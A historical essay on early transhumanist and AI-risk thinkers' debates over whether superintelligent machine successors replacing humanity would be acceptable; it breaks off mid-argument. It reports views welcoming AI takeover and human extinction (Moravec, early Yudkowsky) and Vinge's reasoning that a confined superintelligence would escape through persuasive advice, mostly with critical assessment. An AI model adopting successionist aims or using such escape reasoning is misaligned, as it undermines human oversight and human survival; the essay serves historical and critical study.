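# Human Survival or Successor Minds: How Early Transhumanists and AI-Risk Thinkers Weighed Extinction by AI

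## The question, the people who asked it and the records they left

Transhumanists hold that people may use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, the brain's capacity and perhaps the body itself. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and the modern movement dates from the late 1980s. Some of its members expected machines more intelligent than any person within a few decades. This led them to argue about whether it would be a catastrophe, a worthwhile sacrifice or an acceptable succession if such machines replaced humanity. Roboticists and the first people to worry about AI risk joined the argument, which ran in its early form until about 2010.

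### One case, three losses

Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and it kills everyone. It then builds a civilisation that does better than humanity did by any standard, including knowledge, art and happiness. What has the world lost?

People at the time put the case in almost those terms. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) accepted as an ally anyone who believed that the coming change would "exterminate humanity and go on to better things". Later in the manifesto, he imagined superintelligences that had no particular reason to be fond of humans and broke them up for spare atoms. He wrote that the superintelligences might be right and humans wrong, in which case people whose minds had grown enough to understand the issues would agree and kill themselves.

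The most obvious loss from extinction by AI would be the people now living. Each of them would lose the rest of their life, and nothing the machines achieved later would give it back.

In another version of the story, nobody dies by violence. People stop having children, live long and comfortable lives, and leave the planet to the machines. Many readers will still feel that something has gone wrong, even though there are no victims in the ordinary sense. They object to the end of the human species, and whether someone objects to that is a separate question from whether they object to murder.

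In a further variation, the machines feel nothing and spend their time turning matter into copies of some worthless object. The universe then contains no valuable minds, or none that originated on Earth. The original case rules this out by stipulation. Everyone alive dies and the species loses its future, but successor minds remain, meaning intelligent beings that carry on after humanity and might count as its heirs. Later philosophers call the end of our species "terminal extinction" and its end without successors "final extinction". Nick Bostrom's older term, "existential risk", covers threats to Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential, a category that includes more than humans.

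Uploading blurs these distinctions. The idea is to scan a brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, then run that network on a computer so that the mind carries on as software. Someone who expected to upload could foresee a world with no human bodies and believe that nobody had died. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the person survives the transfer, so two of them could foresee the same future and disagree about whether people had moved into software or been killed.

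### The communities

Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The name means the opposite of entropy. Extropians were libertarian in the early years and keen on nearly every technology that might extend or enhance human life. Their mailing list, which started in 1991 or 1992, matters more here than the institute because the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, Yudkowsky and others argued there. In 1998 the philosophers Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, hoping for a transhumanism that academics could respect.

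Much of the argument depended on the idea of the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) described it as the creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. The statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965 how this intelligence could grow. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Vinge held that prediction fails past that point.

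That last claim is awkward for anyone who looks forward to the successors. At seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, told the extropians that discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and proposed reaching it as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life. But if nobody can say anything about what lies beyond the Singularity, nobody can say that the civilisation there will flourish. The plain case assumes that it will. In practice, people who welcomed succession needed a reason to expect a good one, and a common one was moral convergence, the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled having been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether its ethics would look like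 kindness to humans.

By then Yudkowsky was trying to organise a movement. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. Mark Plus had coined the word, and Yudkowsky asked him for it and added the requirement of work. Another principle, Globalism, required Singularitarians to share whatever fate they foresaw for most of humanity, so nobody could seek a private Singularity. Under these rules, someone who expected human extinction, thought it desirable and worked to bring it about could be a member, provided that he expected to die in it too. The rules show who was eligible to join, but not how many such members there were.

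Yudkowsky opened a Singularitarian mailing list in April 1999. Its better-known successor was SL4, short for Shock Level Four, a level on a scale of how startling a future a person can contemplate calmly. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first SL4 message was sent on 6 February 2000, and Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July that year. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

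The institute's central idea was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that its designers make benevolent to humans and that stays benevolent. The hard part is keeping it that way, because a machine that improves itself rewrites its own workings, and its benevolence has to survive every change.

### Four answers

Most of what these people wrote about replacement by machines falls near one of four positions.

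1. Succession is good, because greater minds are worth more than ours and producing them is the best thing humanity could do. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both wrote of thinking machines as humanity's children.
2. Succession is acceptable if the successors are better than we are. The human deaths are a real cost on this view, and a large enough gain can outweigh them.
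3. Extinction is a catastrophe whatever follows it. The dead had lives to lead and the species had a future, and no amount of flourishing among machines makes up for either.
4. It depends on what the successors value and experience. A world of minds that feel joy and care about worthwhile things may be worth having, while a world of unfeeling machines with a pointless goal is worth nothing, however clever they are.

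The answers depend on what "better" means. Someone who takes it to mean more intelligent will accept brilliant machines that feel nothing, while someone who cares about experience will not. The answers also concern only outcomes, not what people may do to reach them, so one can think a machine civilisation well worth having and still call it murder to kill six billion people for its sake. An interest in Friendly AI does not show which position a person holds. An engineer might want benevolent machines because he thinks human extinction is unforgivable, or because he fears that careless design would produce successors with nothing valuable about them. Successionism, a recent word for the view that replacement by AI would be acceptable or good, fits the first two positions, and can also fit the last if the person is confident about the successors.

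### What survives, and what it is good for

A book's author has months to choose his words and wants to persuade readers, so the book is good evidence of what he was prepared to defend in public. It is poorer evidence of how firmly he believed it or what he said to friends. *Extropy* magazine has the same limits, and it was hard to find for a while because the Extropy Institute's website had decayed. Deku-shrub, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, pieced together most of the issues from 1988 to 1996.

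The extropians' mailing list is the most valuable of these records because people think aloud on a mailing list. Its first years are not publicly available. The list was private then, and members needed a writer's permission to forward a message. When a subscriber asked for a web archive of the old list, Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, replied that anyone who published one would have to get permission from a great many people or take the blame for not doing so. He considered anything of value on the old list essentially lost. He also saw a point in the privacy, since members could speak with some confidence that their views would not get back to an employer, although he thought an anonymous remailer did that job better. If members relied on the rule, they had most reason to be candid in the years that are now missing.

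The list's early messages were missing from public view in 1999, but they still existed in private hands. In June of that year, Harvey Newstrom told the list that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quoted him and replied largely in capitals, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in his own *Re: Nextropians*, told him the same day to relax. More had practically the whole list from its beginning and believed that at least a couple of other people had it too. Publishing the messages would have required consent from everybody who wrote there, the obstacle Freeman had named.

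The public record starts in 1996. Freeman was already directing people to a working web archive of the new list that August, though some later accounts put the start at 1998. The LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages with the successor list, whose archive begins about a year and a half after the first ends. Hardly anyone reads that much, so readers tend to know the list through other people's selections. One selection, from a September 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity, contains fifteen posts by eight people, including four by Hanson (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). These posts are a fair guide to what the most articulate members said, but they can't show what the list as a whole thought.

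Topic rules shaped the smaller lists even more. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a forum for people who wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and he would approve each member himself. He explicitly excluded the question of whether a future is desirable in principle. He also barred philosophy, ethics and morality, except that a member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. All other such discussion belonged on the extropians' list. Silence about extinction on the Singularitarians' list is therefore no evidence that its members were indifferent to it. Members also had to treat any message not marked public as semi-confidential, so quoting the list's archive would require care.

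A similar sorting had happened informally the year before. In September 1998, the founder of a new mailing list on achieving superintelligence got a reply titled *Singularity mailing list*. It recommended a different list, on preparing for the Singularity and surviving it, and its writer thought the two would supplement each other nicely. Reading only one of them gives a lopsided idea of what worried people.

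SL4 was looser, but Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over going through the basics again. A moderator could easily have seen the question of whether humanity's survival matters as one of the basics.

Yudkowsky's web manifestos are hard to date because he revised them in place, under the original heading. *The Singularitarian Principles* is dated 1 January 2000 but also carries a note of revision on 19 April 2001. Its passage on spare atoms says that the invention of Friendly AI has complicated matters, and Timelines dates the first release of his *Creating Friendly AI* to 18 April 2001, one day before the revision. At least part of the passage is therefore probably later than the heading suggests, but the revised text alone does not show which sentences. In *The Plan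 to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky left the old text standing and added a note at the top warning that much of it had become obsolete since July 2000. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is easier to date because he printed a version history at the back. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, which is a reason not to take these texts for his present views but does not make them worse evidence of his views at the time.

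Dates can be wrong even in documents from the time. The announcement of the Singularitarian list, posted on 5 April 1999, gives the launch date once as 11 April and once as "Sunday, March 11th". March must be a slip, because 11 April 1999 was a Sunday and 11 March was a Thursday. Timelines repeats the mistake.

Recollections have the opposite fault from list messages, because their writers know what happened later. *About MIRI*, a page on the institute's website, says that its founders set out in 2000 to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised there would be a problem of aligning such AI with human values. The page acknowledges that the term "alignment" came more than a decade later. But according to Timelines, the institute's tax filings give its purpose from 2000 to 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".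 The two accounts can both be true, since a charity files its return after the year in question, and a person can use the word "Friendly" well before he sees how hard it is to make AI friendly. Still, a reader with only MIRI's account would suppose that the founders at first sought only speed, and would not guess how early friendliness became part of the official purpose.

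## Books that welcomed machine successors, and their critics

The case for machine successors was in print twelve years before the Singularity Institute was founded. Stories of machines that destroy their makers are older. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the word "robot" to one of them, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which a robot labour force destroys its human creators. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, described a fairly similar outcome in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and told his readers to help bring it about.

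### Moravec's premises

Everything in these books depends on machines that think as well as people do. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) estimated how much computing that would take. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million fibres leave it, and each carries a signal ten times a second about some feature of the image, such as a spot or a movement. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise between these ratios, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

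Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected supercomputers to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. The factor of 10,000 is a guess, but at that rate a tenfold error would shift the date by less than seven years. The software was less certain. He hoped to get it by building robots that acquired abilities in roughly the order animals had evolved them.

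Moravec then argued that what people inherit has long been moving out of their genes. Evolution produced animals that learn, some of those animals began to teach each other, and humans later stored their knowledge in libraries and computers. Culture still needs human bodies to survive. But once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children* includes his description of the resulting world, in which cultural change has swept the human race away and "its own artificial progeny" have usurped its place.

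Moravec regarded the machines as descendants because they would carry on human culture. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he conceded that robots could rather quickly "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it did many people, because he thought of the robots as "ourselves in more potent form". He concluded that people should give them every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute.

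The premise about culture does not support that conclusion on its own. Even if much of what one generation hands to the next is information, and machines could hold all of it, it doesn't follow that the information was what made human lives worth living. The machines would preserve human culture in the same sense as a library that outlasts its last reader.

Moravec also had an argument for people who did not want machines to replace them. In a passage that Yudkowsky relayed to the extropian list, he argued that even an immortal cannot hope to survive unchanged. Anyone who lives long enough has to keep adapting until little of the original person remains, and he thought death differed from this only in being more abrupt. He therefore thought it made "no ultimate difference" whether machines carried the human heritage forward on their own. This seems to be the weakest step, since the same reasoning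 would excuse ordinary murder. A woman of thirty may expect to change beyond recognition over ten thousand years and still want to live those years, which an early death would take from her.

Finally, he thought that nobody could stop the process. Each improvement in robots would benefit whoever made, sold or used them, so intelligent machines were inevitable, barring a cataclysm. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Charles Platt quotes him comparing people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Inevitability would make resistance a waste of effort, but it would not justify approval. It is also hard to reconcile with the advice to give the machines every advantage, which has little point if nobody's help makes much difference.

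### A comfortable retirement, for a while

Moravec expected humans to survive for a time after robots could outdo them. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he predicted that general-purpose robots with the brainpower of reptiles would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. By then companies would need no human workers. Humans would still have the vote and would use it to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

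The companies would obey because their makers would write the law into their software, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Other clauses would require law-abiding companies to suppress any that went rogue. People could improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up the pension, the vote, legal standing as a human and residence on Earth, in return for a payment large enough to set up a home in space.

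Moravec called these emigrants "Exes", a word he also used for the space divisions of robot companies whose parent firms had failed. Exes would redesign themselves as they liked. The laws in the former companies' software would matter less and less, because no human voters would be there to direct the changes. An Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, with a competitor taking over its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec wrote that this might be a routine fate for humans who stayed too long on Earth before leaving. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption, and he compared them to graduates meeting company recruiters and to Faust taking bids for his soul.

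Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet for their own purposes. He did not think the people who had stayed on Earth would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He also expected the machines to take a historical interest in their ancestors and to recreate human civilisation in a simulation, down to the atoms, using very little of their resources. In his forecast, then, the people alive at the time die and the species ends, with possible resurrection as compensation.

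In *After Life*, Moravec admitted that people who hoped to live for aeons would be disappointed to be "grandly upstaged" by their artificial progeny, and he proposed that they join in by uploading instead. In his scenario, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates the tissue. The patient can press a button to switch between tissue and program to check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec did not expect uploaded people to stay themselves for long, because they would copy themselves, trade memories and merge until life, death and identity lost their old meanings.

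### Minsky's children

Minsky's (1994) *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, approached the subject through medicine. Human bodies wear out, and he doubted that biology could do much about it. Surgeons already replaced some organs, so he expected them in time to replace all the others, and eventually every part of the brain. He thought a mind was small enough to reproduce. Experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer suggested that people retain no more than about two bits per second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold in 1994.

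People who did all this would be turning themselves into machines. On whether machines would then replace us, Minsky said it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them", and he preferred Moravec's idea of mind children. He ended by asking whether robots would inherit the earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children."

Minsky's article uses the word "children" for two things. One is a person who has replaced her brain piece by piece. In her case the division between us and them does fade, because she has survived the change. The other is a new mind that somebody designs. Minsky asked how many such minds people should make, what they should know and who should decide their attributes, and these questions treat the new minds as separate from us. He did not say what would happen to people who declined to change. He also did not predict that machines would kill anyone, so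 his last lines are weak evidence that he accepted human extinction in the sense Moravec did.

Minsky made a point that Moravec's argument lacks. He complained that traditional ethics treats individuals as the only things of value, when cultures and sciences matter too. Someone who agrees can argue that much of value would survive the last human, provided that the successors kept those cultures and sciences going. Minsky seems to have cared about that condition, since he wrote that our job was to see that the work of evolution did not end in "meaningless waste".

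### Are they really children?

When Platt spoke of the machines bringing about humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) reasoned that machines that grow from people, learn their skills and "share our goals and values" can count as children of human minds. Recent defenders of succession still draw on this idea, so it still matters how well the comparison with parenthood fits machines.

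Parents usually die before their children, but they die of age or illness, whereas in the future that Moravec described to Platt, people die because their successors want the planet. Comparing the machines to children suits a gentler story, in which humans retire, have no more children and leave the Earth to the machines. Moravec did propose legal protections for the retired. Platt objected that the rules for policing rogue companies were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said that everything would depend on how people created it.

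The comparison of machine successors to children is weak on consent, because most parents choose to have children. Platt asked about the rights of people who did not welcome relentless progress, and Moravec first answered that they would get used to it. He then said that the market would leave them free, since anyone could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later a cleverer one. But in his scenario, the machines that take over grow out of an abandoned research division in space, not out of robots people chose to bring home, so someone who never bought a robot would still have them as successors.

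Affection offers humans slightly more protection. Platt could see how fond Moravec was of his robots, and Moravec expected household robots to love their owners because people would program them to. But the machines that inherit the future would have no such programming. Moravec said they would be interested in humans for the same reason that people are interested in the origins of life on Earth. That kind of curiosity need not lead to affection, since it has not made people care about bacteria.

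Human children share their parents' values partly through upbringing and partly because they have the same kind of body and brain, with the same appetites and fears. A machine could get only the upbringing. The online post *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* objected that mind children would not think or feel like humans, if only because they would face different problems in surviving. The post's particular worry was that they might exterminate humanity and then quickly die out themselves, leaving no successors.

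Moravec's account of the Exes gives the objection some support. They rewrite themselves at will, and natural selection remains "the final arbiter" of which versions last. He thought decency would survive this because long-lived beings care about their reputations, and trustworthy ones find more partners for joint ventures. That gives Exes a reason to deal honestly with one another, but it would give much less protection to humans with nothing to offer in a joint venture.

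These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. The claim that something valuable would outlast humanity requires only successors whose values and lives are worth having. They don't have to love us, and nobody has to have consented to them. The claim that people now living would lose nothing requires the safety that parents ordinarily enjoy, which Moravec did not claim to guarantee. His advice to give the machines every advantage needs still more justification, because following it means risking other people's lives as well as one's own for the sake of an heir, and it's hard to see how that could be right without those people's consent.

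### Vinge looks for a safer route

Vinge admired Moravec, who he told Platt "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame", but his own outlook was gloomier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked how bad the post-human era could be, answered "pretty bad", and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, though not necessarily the most frightening. Superintelligences, he wrote, would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as components in devices or in larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be quite human-like but so single-minded that in 1993 they would have belonged in a mental hospital, and these creatures might be the closest things left to human beings.

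Vinge doubted that people could keep a superintelligence under control. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines physically or binding them with rules. To argue against confinement, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, he reasoned, they would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its rivals, and that competition would then favour the rivals. Because of this competition, he also thought that laws against building superintelligence would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

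Vinge drew attention to an alternative to pure AI that he called intelligence amplification, in which people become more intelligent with the help of computers. His suggestions ranged from chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers to direct connections between computers and the brain. He thought this would be easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wrote that he had originally hoped it would also be safer, but was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

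The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and treat the people who stayed behind well. Even this troubled him, because a mind that lived forever without growing would end up repeating itself like a loop of tape, and one that kept growing would eventually become so great that he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it once was. Moravec had made almost the same observation and drawn comfort from it. Vinge ended by suggesting that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which makes it hard to assign him any of the four answers to the question of succession. He was clearer about responsibility. He thought people could not prevent the Singularity but would start it, and so had some freedom to choose how it began.

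### De Garis: gods and a war over building them

Hugo de Garis, who had spent years trying to build artificial brains from evolving electronic circuits, described intelligent machines more as gods than as humanity's children. *The Artilect War* (2005), which grew out of earlier essays, uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine with a mind vastly greater than any human's. De Garis predicted that whether to build artilects would dominate the century's politics and divide people into two camps. Cosmists would consider building them a task of almost religious importance and accept the risk that they might exterminate humanity. Terrans would find that risk intolerable and want to forbid artilects. Other people would hope to become artilects by adding artificial parts to their own brains, but he thought Terrans would see little difference between them and the machines.

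He expected humans to go to war over whether to build artilects. Terrans would know they had no chance once artilects existed, so they would have to attack before then. Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. He thought that a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons could kill billions of people, even without a hostile machine, and he called this "gigadeath".

De Garis's work and deepest sympathies were Cosmist, and he thought that creating godlike minds might be the greatest thing humans could do. But he was also frightened of what those minds might do to people. He publicised the Terran case, called for a debate while there was time, and asked his audiences to vote on the question.

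De Garis is more candid than Moravec about what humanity could lose. A Cosmist in his sense can believe an artilect is worth the risk to human lives without pretending that the dead will live on in their machine heirs. But a Terran could grant that an artilect would be worth more than humanity and still deny that Cosmists have the right to risk other people's lives to build one. De Garis's forecast of war is less convincing because it depends on people seeing the decision coming and taking sides in time, whereas Moravec and Vinge both described a long series of useful products, each of which people would want for ordinary reasons.

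### Joy and Goertzel

Moravec had harsh critics long before 2000. Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose had twice used the word "horrific" to describe some of Moravec's ideas. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had a better argument than either of them. In Wired's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he traced his worries to a conversation in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil held that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, but the subject haunted Joy.

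Joy used Moravec's own writing to argue against Moravec's optimism. He quoted a passage from *Robot* about how northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined North and South America. Moravec wrote that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Even if no robot hated humans, robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive prices so high that people could not afford to live. Joy's quotation gives only part of Moravec's forecast, because Moravec relied on taxes and laws to prevent this for a time, though he did not expect the protection to last.

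Joy also rejected the idea that robots would be our children, because he thought their existence would probably be unlike a human one in any sense we understand. People who moved their minds into machines, he added, might lose their humanity. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three fields could produce things that copy themselves, which makes an accident or an attack much harder to contain. This proposal is the part of his case most open to objection. Vinge had already argued that whoever gives up such research hands the advantage to someone else, and a call for restraint does not remove the incentive to continue.

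Joy wrote as an outsider to transhumanism, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, was much closer to it. He found the extropians' writings "vastly more fascinating" than most things he read, shared their irritation with governments that restrict new technology, and admired them for recognising that the human race is not the final stage of cosmic evolution. He objected to the lack of compassion some of them showed when discussing succession by machines, rather than to succession itself.

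His main example was a 1993 exchange between Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. When Dery asked about the social and economic effects of robots, Moravec replied that they were largely irrelevant, because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and what mattered in the long run was what remained. Dery said he would not compare failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, and Moravec answered, "But I would." Goertzel conceded that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate. Even so, the remarks contrast sharply with the comfortable pensions of *The Age of Robots*, which Moravec wrote in the same year. The two can be consistent, since Moravec could want people to have a pleasant retirement and also think that it makes no difference in the long run.

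Goertzel thought the extropians' ethics were at fault. They had noticed that moral codes vary between cultures and have roots in biology, and some had concluded that knowledge and power were sounder things to value. Four or five years earlier, he had suggested on their mailing list that compassion might be an ethical universal. By his account, he got some flaming and some refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand, and then the members returned to their previous topics. He feared a distant future in which cyborg despots would cite extropian writings to argue that humans would become obsolete anyway, so it hardly mattered if someone killed them off sooner. He wanted "a humanist transhumanism", with compassion that would outlive the human body.

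Goertzel's criticism concerns how people treat each other on the way to a succession, which Moravec's argument about long-run outcomes leaves out. It is less reliable as a description of the extropians. Goertzel admitted that they had no orthodoxy and that Max More's ideal superman would "exude benevolence". He knew only one extropian well, the programmer Sasha Chislenko, who once said half-jokingly that people who couldn't pay for air should suffocate, but who was unfailingly kind and generous in life. Goertzel also called Moravec a hero of the movement, although some members of its mailing list were hostile to both Moravec and Minsky.

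### Readers and believers

Neither the books nor the attacks on them show how many people agreed. Moravec listed eighteen reviews of *Robot* on his web page, from *Nature* and the *New York Times* to a science-fiction magazine, but a book can be widely reviewed without persuading its reviewers. Readers who agreed could also be agreeing with different things. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's review of *Mind Children*, described the book as forecasting a new branch on the tree of life, at a time when other writers were documenting how humans pruned it. A reader could welcome the new branch without wanting humans to go extinct.

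Minsky came closest to measuring opinion, taking informal polls when he tried out the ideas in his article on several groups. He was amazed that at least three quarters of the audience seemed to think human lives were already too long. His scientist friends had few such doubts and said they could use many centuries. The result he reported concerned long life, so it doesn't show how many of those people would have accepted robots as their heirs.

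## What the mailing-list archives show

People who had read Moravec and Minsky argued on the extropians' list, sometimes several times a day, and the archive includes both their objections and the answers. Two of the arguments bear directly on replacement by machines. The first, in September 1998, was about whether humans could understand their successors at all. In the second, which lasted at least eighteen months, Yudkowsky and a subscriber who signed his messages "den Otter" disagreed about whether anybody should let AI come first.

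### Understanding the successors

Anyone who approves or disapproves of machine successors must think it possible to predict something about them. Vinge's claim that prediction fails past the Singularity puts that in doubt, and the idea that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect seems to support him. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, argued that this comparison proves less than people suppose. An insect understands nothing, but its instincts amount to a model of the world that covers humans well enough for the insect's purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape humans who want to catch them, and fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive around us. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts.

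Finney leaves out how insects got their models of humans. Natural selection produced them over a vast number of generations by killing insects with the wrong instincts, but humans may not get many attempts at a superintelligence. Models this simple also wouldn't help humans judge whether a machine civilisation should take their place, because that requires knowing what the machines value, and a butterfly knows nothing like that about humans.

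Vinge took part through Hanson, who forwarded his messages. On 16 September, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of another few years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. These claims are much weaker than saying that prediction fails. Hanson, who had wanted a claim precise enough to test, gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans.

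Another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the Singularity was more like a horizon. As people approached it, their intelligence would grow, so they would see further and go on thinking of themselves as human. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might see it that way, but he expected a change about as large as the one from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He wrote that "horizon" seemed the wrong word for a four-cell embryo's development into a child, and he found it hard to see such a process as "us" moving along to better things. If he was right, people who joined the machines to avoid being replaced might be replaced anyway.

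Mitchell Porter closed the discussion with a joke, announcing that he had listed the possible outcomes of the Singularity and flipped a coin to discover what would happen. He reported that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible and would not raise humans to its own level, but that whether it would leave them alone remained uncertain. Yudkowsky was using the same method seriously six months later.

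### Den Otter's alternative

Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, replied on 7 September to a message in which Yudkowsky had reconciled himself to human extinction. Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers", the list's word for superintelligences, would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. This idea, which also appears in *The Singularitarian Principles*, therefore goes back at least to 1998. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was certain to die within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it was so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater". He added that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%.

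Den Otter proposed to win the race instead. He wrote that only a handful of people grasped what was coming and that most of them were transhumanists, which gave them a huge advantage. He said they should get rich by any effective means, set up a research facility and turn themselves into superintelligences by gradual uploading and augmentation, rather than start from AI. In a later message, he said his general goal was infinite existence under the best possible conditions and his motive was enlightened self-interest.

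By March 1999 den Otter was writing that a rational person will "delay the Singularity at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend ...". He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because humans could not predict it and would be wholly at its mercy, and he would rather have no Singularity at all.

The rule applies to uploaded humans as much as to machines. Lorrey pointed out that somebody has to be first, so if everyone guards against the first Power, nobody will ever upload. Den Otter replied that he trusted no one, and that a small group bound by contract should therefore transcend at the same moment. But each member would still have to rely on the others not to jump ahead at any point while transcending. That November, in a message that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky called him the only person self-consistent enough to admit that not wanting AIs to transcend meant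 not wanting anyone else to either. Den Otter corrected him slightly, saying that he objected to anyone having a head start.

Den Otter, the list's most persistent opponent of AI successors, objected to them mainly because they might kill him, and little of his argument was a defence of humanity. He wanted to test uploading on animals and then on "clueless" but eager volunteers, such as serious gamers, who would not grasp its full potential. He wrote that people too suspicious to join the project would "die like the lemmings they are". He did argue in passing, however, that good people among the uploads would protect everyone else.

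### The calculation of 25 March 1999

Yudkowsky answered den Otter's rule within hours, arguing on den Otter's own selfish terms. If AI Powers are hostile, he wrote, human-based Powers will almost certainly be hostile too. In that case, only the first person to transcend would end up as a Power. With six billion people in the world, a given person's chance of being first would be one in six billion, and everyone would have a reason to sabotage the rest. Even someone unusually well placed would have at most a one in a hundred chance.

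AI would be possible much earlier than uploading, and delay would make a war that killed everyone more likely. Yudkowsky had already given his dates in a message that den Otter quoted that morning. He expected a war before 2015 fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines that manipulate matter at the scale of molecules. He thought the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself into a Power was 2020, and for a human to do so, 2040. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival.

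Yudkowsky did not write the argument as a formula, but it compares two products. Let *A* be the chance that AI arrives before the war, and *b* the chance that it is benevolent. Let *U* be the chance that uploading arrives before both the war and AI, and *w* the chance that a given person then wins. Building AI is the better bet for that person when

*A* × *b* > *U* × *w*

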